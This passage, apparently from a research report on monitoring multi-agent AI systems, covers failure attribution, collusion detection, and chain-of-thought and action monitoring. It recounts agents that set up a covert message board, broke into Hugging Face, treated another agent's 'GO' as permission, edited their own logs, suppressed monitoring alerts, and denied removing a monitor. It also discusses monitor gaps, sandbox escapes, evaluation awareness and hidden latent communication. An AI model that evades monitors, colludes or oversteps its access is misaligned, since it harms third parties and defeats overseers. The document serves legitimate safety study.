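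Idowu and colleagues propose giving this work to overseer agents, which watch both behaviour and messages and have no stake in the task. They would also audit some runs at random, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. An auditor could replay a run with some of the agents' messages removed and see whether the coordination persists. Other agents could earn rewards for reporting collusion, though this might encourage false reports. Idowu and colleagues do not test these proposals on language-model agents.

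A screen might catch the wrong loan figure if the bank had the applicant's earlier accounts, because the company's revenue would seem to have grown about tenfold in a year.

### Which agent erred, and at which step?

An alarm or a failed result doesn't identify the mistake behind it. Failure attribution is the search for the responsible agent and step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the mistake by imagining a repair. Take a failed run, replace one agent's action with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the original action was a decisive error. In symbols, let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one:

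step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs, 126 from algorithmically assembled teams of agents and 58 from Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, almost half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

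Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same mistakes. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. These are the averages over both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
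| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log at once helped GPT-4o compare the agents but made it worse than chance at finding the faulty step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps. A combined method used the whole log to choose which agent to blame, then checked only that agent's steps. This raised the accuracy of finding the faulty step in the Magentic-One logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

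The methods were more accurate across many runs than on individual ones. All three correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve, but it would be a poor basis for blaming an agent in a particular run.

Several groups improved on these results in 2026. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into subtasks and has a language model describe what success at each one would look like. The method works backwards through the failed subtasks to separate the step that introduced a false claim from the steps that only used it, and it ignores errors that the agents later corrected.

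Liao and colleagues start from the final symptom, which in the loan example is the recommendation. They trace its inputs back through the graph, then move forward and mark where each error appears, spreads, changes or disappears. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four possible causes. A language model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure, without running the agents again.

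Newer models also do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models to find the step that caused the failure in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Source and method | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4o, one step at a time, no correct answer given | 15.3% | 8.8% |
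| Wang and colleagues: causal graph | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues: error spread, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Terra, direct question | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.8, direct question | 46.0% | 39.3% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages cover only about half of the logs, and Liao and colleagues report 45.6% for Wang's method on the algorithm-built teams, not 52.0%. Still, the best systems now find the exact step in about half of the shorter runs and more than a third of the longer ones.

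Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not enough to solve the problem, but their evidence comes mostly from open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, among which size made little difference. All five commercial models they tested found the right step far more often than any of the small ones. The small models seem to contain information they don't use. Activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal states, found the right step in 37% to 48% of the shorter runs, while the best prompts found it in 11% to 24%.

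Attributing a failure is difficult partly because experts can disagree about the right answer. In the loan example, Zhang and colleagues' rule attributes the failure to the reader, because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the bad recommendation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* would attribute it to the checker, because checking the accounts was its job and the bank could still have avoided the mistake at that point. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a dataset that includes several expert perspectives on a failure.

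The most direct way to test an answer is to correct the suspected step and rerun the agents from there. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, this raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Rerunning is practical only if the agents can repeat their actions safely. All of these tests also start from a run already known to have failed, whereas a monitor usually has to detect the failure itself.

### Pausing, correcting and escalating

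The right response depends on how strong the monitor's evidence is and on whether anyone can undo the next action. Idowu and colleagues suggest escalating the response as the evidence gets stronger. A weak signal leads to closer scrutiny, so that, apart from random audits, only suspicious cases get more intensive review. Stronger evidence leads to an audit and limits on what the agents can send one another. If the audit confirms a problem, the operator can take away an agent's tools, suspend it or ban it. People should also be able to freeze the whole system.

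Pausing the loan application does little harm until the bank pays out the money. The monitor could hold the recommendation while the reader checks the accounts again. The analyst, the checker and the writer have all relied on the figure in the reader's message, so correcting that message alone would not be enough. The graph of steps shows which of their results need recalculating and which parts of the application can be kept.

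Barbi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that fixing one agent may not fix the group. When the researchers reset only the agent that had triggered the alarm, Qwen's success rate fell slightly, from 59.8% to 56.6%. One likely reason is that the earlier messages, including any false ones, were still in the conversation.

Penalties can not only stop a single run but also change what agents learn to do. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing agents learned to collude. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, and at the highest penalties it almost disappeared. These were simple learning programs in an artificial market. On a real platform, a developer could slightly change a banned agent and bring it back under a new name, so a ban would work only if the platform could recognise the agent.

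## Can a monitor see every channel through which agents communicate?

Every method in the last section analyzes a record of agents' communication. The first condition for interaction monitoring is that this record covers the channels agents use, including any their developers never intended.

A designed channel is one that developers provide for communication, such as a group chat, a messaging tool or a handover from one agent to the next. Developers can log whatever passes through it. An improvised channel is any other place where one agent can leave information that another can find. Suppose the three agents that bought the office chairs could no longer message each other but could all edit the company's supplier list. The budget agent could still write "bill delivery separately" in the comments column. A monitor that read only messages would see that the purchase was approved but miss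 the comment.

Nobody can list in advance every shared file, calendar or database that agents might use to communicate. But a message needs a writer and a reader, so it should leave a trace in both agents' transcripts, whatever channel they use. An overseer can therefore watch either the places agents share or the agents themselves. Watching the agents is more general because it can reveal channels nobody thought of, but it requires a complete transcript of every agent that might take part.

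### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

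These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

The agents communicated through OpenAI's internal service for installing software packages. Many agents shared it, and its makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another, as Wijk and colleagues note. OpenAI ran the service partly as a security measure, so that agents would not have to contact public websites directly. It connected all 719,400 possible pairs of the 1,200 agents.

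Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws. The automatic scorer would have accepted those flags, but the agents wrongly concluded that it would check their methods, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

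The first messages date from two months before the attack. OpenAI's post and OpenAI's technical report describe both what the agents did and what the company noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | One left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | |
| May 26 | Some reached the internet, partly with information from the notes | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
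| June 26–27 | Some gained administrator access to the package service | Responders to an alert found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy activity made the service fail | Staff rebuilt it, which cleared the board, and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board | |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | |
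| July 19–21 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack |

People at OpenAI saw the improvised channel at least twice before the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. Clearing the board also gained little time. The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and by 17:00 the next day some had found another way to communicate.

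OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring techniques in its review.

### How the agents delegated work

An agent started the main board to ask for help with a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founding agent sent it a file of notes and handed over the research.

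This second agent became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work that began with the coordinator. Some assignments went to recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. The agents also used commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work, though these did not always succeed.

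The attack on Hugging Face was mostly the work of other organisers. The founding agent asked whether anyone had login details for the site, and another agent found some exposed on the internet and posted them. Once agents confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. Stopping the coordinator alone probably would not have prevented the attack.

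Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main organisers, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, though the agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer.

### What one transcript could not show

A monitor could have flagged the behaviour from any one of several hundred transcripts, without comparing them. Agents wrote openly about their discovery, which one described as "a covert mailbox among agents", and many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

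The joint record was more useful for working out what was happening and who had started it. The founding agent's own transcript is misleading because the agent concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when most had come across the board it had started.

The joint record also shows where instructions came from. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then took a message with the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline as authorisation. A monitor reading only that agent's transcript might conclude that someone in charge had approved the action. The board shows that the message came from another agent, which had no right to give permission.

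The messages also help explain some failures. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs while testing ideas for the group. These would look like ordinary failures in a list of test results, but the recruiters' messages show that other agents had asked for the experiments and used what they learned.

Shutting down one agent would leave its discoveries on the board for others to use. So to contain the incident, OpenAI needed to find the board, work out which agents had read it and cut off the access they had shared.

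### How complete was the investigators' record?

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. They had help from AI analysts, which made errors. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

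| What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of unauthorised communication through the package service that was on the main board | At least 95%, according to OpenAI |
| Share of activity on the main board that came from agents in the transcript data | Well over 95% |
| Share of agents' activity on the board that the transcripts include | A little over 90% |
| Share of communication that took place outside the package service | A small minority, with no figure |

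For the second estimate, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. This sample is too small for a very precise estimate. Even if they had traced all 100, a true share of 97% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The third figure is lower because most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. They also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times to put events in order.

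The estimates are least reliable for channels that nobody has found. Most of the transcripts came from a search for traces of the main board, so agents that used only other channels would probably be missing. The investigators did find agents exchanging files through outside services. But to measure how much communication they had missed, they would have needed transcripts chosen without reference to the board.

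A complete record can also be false if agents alter it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found that agents had altered parts of their own records. The changes they found were all small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed and thought it unlikely that the copy they used had changed in any important way.

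### How much of OpenAI's traffic was open to monitoring?

The July tests were one gap in a larger monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for other gaps. They could see OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate what fraction of agents' activity the system monitored.

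*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of agent traffic through OpenAI's Responses API was eligible for monitoring. The API lets programs send requests to OpenAI's models, and the estimate covers models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. METR considered the range very uncertain. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

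The monitor did not read all eligible traffic, meaning the traffic it was supposed to read. An agent on a long task sometimes has to compress what it remembers before it can continue, and the monitor did not check these steps. METR estimates that this left about a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unread between May and July. Even with no other gaps, the monitor would therefore have covered about 89% of Codex traffic in those months. OpenAI staff had found the problem before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there.

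The monitor also ran only when an agent returned control to its user. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent that kept working during the same period could have postponed its checks indefinitely. The researchers could not determine whether any agent had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. The percentages describe the system on or before July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

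Accounts seem to conflict on whether training runs were monitored. Constantin reports that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, but OpenAI wrote in August that it had been monitoring many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs before the incident. The two statements may refer to different monitors.

Agents can also weaken monitoring themselves. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two agents that did this during ordinary engineering work. One suppressed the alerts that would have reached people. The other removed a monitor from a system it was moving, then denied doing so when the user asked. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitor could still see the launching agent, but not what the new deployment did.

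METR recommends that the company count every request its models process and compare the total with the monitor's log. This check does not depend on the agents' cooperation. If the models handled a million requests in a day and the monitor logged 930,000, someone has to account for the other 70,000. METR also recommends monitoring at regular intervals, whether or not an agent has finished its turn, and requiring explicit approval for any request that will go unmonitored.

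This comparison would expose an unmonitored agent, even one that nobody knew was running, but not an agent running on another company's models. No single organisation has the total for agents that meet on the open internet.

### Making coverage a claim that outsiders can test

A company can say that it monitors its agents without saying how many of them it monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about their monitoring, which independent evaluators working inside the company would test. Hobbhahn is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covert attempts to subvert their developers).

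The first of the six claims is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its own models. Others are that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. The claims concern only whether people would notice an agent evading a monitor and disclose the incident properly, not sandboxes or other ways of limiting damage.

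The approach borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The evaluator tries to verify or disprove the developer's claims. One unmonitored setting is enough to disprove the coverage claim, so the July tests would have disproved it. An evaluator could also start a harmless test agent in each setting and check whether it appears in the monitor's log.

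*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, because an all-or-nothing claim doesn't show how large a gap is. An overall average can hide the most dangerous gap. A company that monitored all its coding agents and none of its cybersecurity tests could truthfully report 98% coverage if the tests made up 2% of its traffic. GovAI also wants companies to report how long they take to detect an attack.

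Public reporting also depends on what evaluators are free to disclose. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from METR and Redwood's October summary, and the two evaluators could not disclose those details on their own. In November, Apollo Research announced a four-month pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot will examine whether models subvert controls and whether their reasoning would reveal it, but monitoring coverage is not one of its four stated areas.

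### Identities, protected logs and fewer shared stores

A persistent agent identity is a label that the operator assigns to an agent and that stays with it wherever it acts. In May and June, many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for the package service, so an overseer could not tell from the login which agent had written a note. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, but agents could still write to the rebuilt service without logging in. On the new board they chose their own names, and some impersonated others. The agents eventually developed a way to sign their messages. An identity helps an overseer only if the operator controls it and every shared service requires it.

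Permanent identities harm privacy most when agents work for members of the public. If one agent books a medical appointment and applies for a loan, a permanent identity lets anyone with both records connect them. The operator could give the agent a different label at each service and keep the list that links them, but people would have to trust the operator with that list. Using a new identity for every task would protect privacy better, but it would also make it harder to notice an agent that misbehaves a little in each task. Checking identities also adds some work to every request.

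Logs need protection from the agents they describe. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as critical to security. In July, agents could change copies of logs on their own machines, but OpenAI kept the authoritative record elsewhere. Even a log that no agent can edit will be wrong if the information sent to it is false. A second, independent record can help, such as the package service's log of what an agent requested.

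A complete log also contains everything the agents read, including customers' documents and company secrets. OpenAI took precautions to protect this sensitive material. The researchers who tested its monitoring system in July and August worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, and had an escort while on site. In the investigation of the July incident, Wijk and colleagues could publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. Deleting logs sooner would reduce the risk of a leak, but a 30-day limit would have erased the first notes in this case, which appeared more than two months before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

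Giving agents fewer shared places to write to would remove channels instead of monitoring them, but it can mean repeating work. If 1,000 agents each need the same two gigabytes of software, a shared store downloads it from outside once, while 1,000 separate stores download two terabytes in all. A shared store that agents can read but not change avoids most of this repetition without opening a channel, provided that one agent's activity leaves nothing there for another to see.

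OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says the wider response, which included pausing some training, caused significant costs and delays to its research, but does not say how much isolation contributed.

Isolation is also impractical for agents that are supposed to work together. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate and communicate, and believes the unauthorised messaging began when agents applied this training in settings where they were meant to work alone. A developer can give agents that need to communicate a single logged channel, and raise an alarm if they use any other.

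## Can a monitor understand what agents write?

The second condition for interaction monitoring is that agents' messages mean what they appear to mean and contain the information a monitor needs. Otherwise, even a complete log is not useful. The messages in the July incident largely met this condition, since the agents wrote about their message board and the attack in ordinary English.

The chair purchase shows how a monitor can have a complete log and still miss what the agents are doing. If the quoting agent's reasoning includes the sentence "delivery takes us over the limit, so I'll ask for two invoices", a monitor that reads it can raise an alarm at once. Without that sentence, the transcript contains only a polite request for itemised billing. The monitor might also miss the trick if the agents have their own name for it or exchange something other than text.

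AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Legible text is one source of that evidence. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measuring how well monitors perform could show how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

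### Why written reasoning is informative

A language model produces one token at a time, and in a standard design each token passes through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence before it writes something. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that standard models cannot do long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, some of the reasoning should appear in the text.

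A model can carry out a simple plan without writing it down. Asking for two invoices takes only a step or two, and according to the brief, reading the chain of thought will miss this kind of harm. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, which exposes some simple misbehaviour too, but further training could change this habit.

The best-known case for reading the text anyway is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that when AI systems reason in human language, overseers have a rare chance to look for the intent to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues also expect some misbehaviour to go unnoticed, and they call the opportunity fragile because developers could lose it through choices made for other reasons.

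*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test that suggests how much seeing an agent's chain of thought (CoT) can help a monitor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra monitored for sabotage and had to give its verdict without writing any reasoning of its own. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the bad cases when it saw only the agent's actions, and 99% when it also saw the agent's chain of thought. The older, less capable GPT-5.5 did about as well, catching 56% and 99%. Seeing the chain of thought would help less with agents that kept their plans out of it.

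An overseer who sees a model's reasoning as well as its outputs can also detect misleading answers by comparing the two. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its own chain of thought.

A chain of thought does not record all of a model's computation. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, and it got 77% right. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, even though the numbers contained nothing about the problem. The extra tokens probably gave the model more room to compute before it had to answer, but a monitor reading them would have seen only counting.

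### How much can models work out without writing?

If a model can solve harder problems without writing, it can also make more of its plans without leaving a written trace. AISI tracks this ability in tests it runs before companies release their models. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

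The article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had previously tested reached only about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how long the student would need, not how long the models took.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and finds that the improvement is uneven. These are some of the scores without written reasoning:

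| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of references | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Open-ended strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The first row is the most direct test of following steps in sequence. Each step depends on the answer to the previous one, as in "who manages the person who manages Ana?" Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten steps.

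To summarise such results, the researchers fit a curve relating the success rate to how long tasks take people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was 3 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. The method barely worked for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Its curve therefore hardly fell, and the short-answer tasks gave an implausible horizon of two and a half hours.

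The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's score was nearly perfect gave 9 minutes instead. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. In the comments on the post, a critic objected that Astra might well succeed on some two-hour tasks, and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

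Even the low end is ahead of the same researchers' earlier forecast. Based on data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

It is harder to say what these minutes mean for oversight. A model succeeds only 50% of the time on tasks at its horizon. For an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon was about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included, and a plan with several steps fails if any step fails. Another commenter thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies were moderately competent. But a student could think of the split invoice in much less than 8 minutes.

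OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and its ability to control what the chain of thought contains. The first ability improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, which means the model predicts text better after its initial training. Developers already aim for better prediction, so part of the loss of monitorability comes with ordinary progress. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

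Models may also write less. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it did not intend this. The company disputes a press report that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent.

### Control over the text, and suspicion of being tested

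A monitor can miss reasoning because the model did not need to write it down or because the model deliberately hid it. AISI tested whether models can hide reasoning by telling them to leave specified content out of it while they worked. Recent models managed this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measures whether models can omit content when explicitly told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use. OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over what its written reasoning includes.

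If reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer has to rely more on actions. In another of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI identifies only as DERWENT did so in 32%.

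The 45% covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and even this version refused to try in 64% of runs. So out of every 100 runs, it tried to escape in 36 and got out unnoticed in about 16. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Watching actions therefore works best when the harm is difficult to carry out or when an action is obviously wrong in itself, and neither is true of the split invoice.

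Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that monitoring an agent's reasoning and monitoring its actions support each other. An agent that can reason in private can work out how to make its actions look innocent, while one whose actions nobody watches can do something obviously harmful that takes little reasoning. If a monitor reads both, the agent has to hide both its reasoning and its actions to avoid being caught.

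Models also suspect more often that they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

Such suspicion weakens the evidence from any test of monitorability. A model may write more or less openly in a test than at work, where it has less reason to think anyone is reading. The 96% is not a rate of deception, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently. If evaluators count suspicions by reading the chain of thought, the figure could also become misleading in future, because a model that stopped writing its suspicions down would appear to have fewer of them.

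The companies report a similar decline. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant drop in monitorability for Astra. But even when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

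In May, AISI had explained why it expected this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It mainly concludes that overseers depend on features of current AI systems that are not guaranteed, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to recognise tests. AISI's summary of the same research, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that these problems could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the features involved. It lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for evidence, alongside reasoning, actions and internal activations.

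### When agents invent their own words

Messages between agents can become unclear even if no agent is hiding anything. Agents that work together for a long time develop shorthand, as colleagues do. In this process, called language drift, one agent coins a term, another repeats it, and soon every agent uses it without explanation. An overseer who arrives later may not understand the term because they haven't seen the earlier messages that the agents rely on.

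The New York company Emergence has observed AI agents creating phrases and shared meanings in simulated societies where they interact for weeks. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that the agents began doing this within days, although nobody had told them to invent a language. Agents built on DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" for a bot that makes tools for other programs. Agents built on Anthropic's models used "name-first" to praise an agent that took responsibility for a statement by putting its name to it.

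These terms are easy to explain one at a time but much harder to follow in combination, as in one DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". The agents used "demurrage", a real word, to mean a tax on idle wealth, but knowing this does little to explain the rest of the sentence.

The agents used these terms openly, and an outsider could understand some of them, so the article's headline is misleading when it calls them "secret codes". For example, agents built on Mistral's models repeated "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn one another that others would judge them by their past behaviour. Language drift also differs from secret collusion, in which agents choose their words so that an overseer will misunderstand.

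Whether the agents intended the result may make little difference to a monitor. Suppose the chair agents first split an invoice in March and wrote openly about why. By June they write only "do this one like March". A monitor that scores each message separately will not flag this. A monitor with the full history could find the March messages and work out what the phrase means, but it has to read much more to do so.

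The examples from Emergence show that agents' language can drift, but they were chosen for their oddness, so they don't show how often drift would cause a monitor to miss something. A fairer test would give a monitor the same harmful conversations both in plain English and in the agents' own terms, and compare the true positive rates. The results would also depend on whether the monitor had seen the earlier messages. An AI monitor can search months of logs for the origin of a term far more easily than a person can.

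An operator could also require agents to write important messages in a fixed form, with fields for the supplier, the total price and the reason for the request. This would leave less room for private vocabulary in those fields, but the agents might lose some of the flexibility that makes natural language useful.

### Communication without text

Drift makes text harder to interpret, but a monitor still has text to read. Developers could also let agents exchange internal states, or latents, instead of text. Latents are the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. At present, an agent normally converts these numbers into words, and the next agent converts the words back into numbers. Passing the numbers on directly would skip both conversions.

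An agent could send far more information in a single internal state than in a single token of text. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. An internal state of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits, though much of that capacity may be redundant and the receiving agent may not be able to use all of it.

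A text monitor could not read these messages. The operator could log every number, which would make the record complete in the sense of the previous condition, but nobody could tell from it whether one agent had told another to split an invoice. A monitor could still see the agents' actions and any text they wrote.

Redwood Research describes several ways agents could share information without using text. They could send each other internal states as messages, store shared memories in that form, or pass on parts of their KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed. *Loss of Oversight* similarly warns about memory stored as vectors and about models that keep updating their own weights between sessions. In both cases, an overseer who can read every message may still be unable to read what the agents remember.

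The same design choices affect reasoning inside one model. In a latent reasoning architecture, the model can feed internal states back into itself and keep working without writing anything. Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether such architectures would become dominant. According to Mills, OpenAI says Astra does not reason in a hidden layer.

Redwood Research wants AI companies to report their systems' opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a system can perform before it has to produce something readable. A standard model's depth is limited because it writes a token after each pass through its layers. A model that loops its internal states back a hundred times before writing would have much greater depth. The measure works less well for communication between agents, since they could share parts of a KV cache while adding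 little depth. Companies would therefore also have to disclose whether agents exchange or store internal states.

The proposal covers internal prototypes as well as released models, provided they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would check the reports, possibly by interviewing staff instead of inspecting the designs. Companies would also run stress tests, trying to get a model to reason, or communicate with other models, in ways that are hard to monitor. Redwood Research acknowledges that the proposal would mean sharing some intellectual property.

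### Why penalising what a monitor sees can backfire

A developer who finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning can penalise them during training, but the penalty applies only to what the monitor detects. The model can avoid it by behaving better or by no longer writing the intentions down. This is called adaptation pressure. An example with invented rewards for the chair purchase shows when each outcome is likely.

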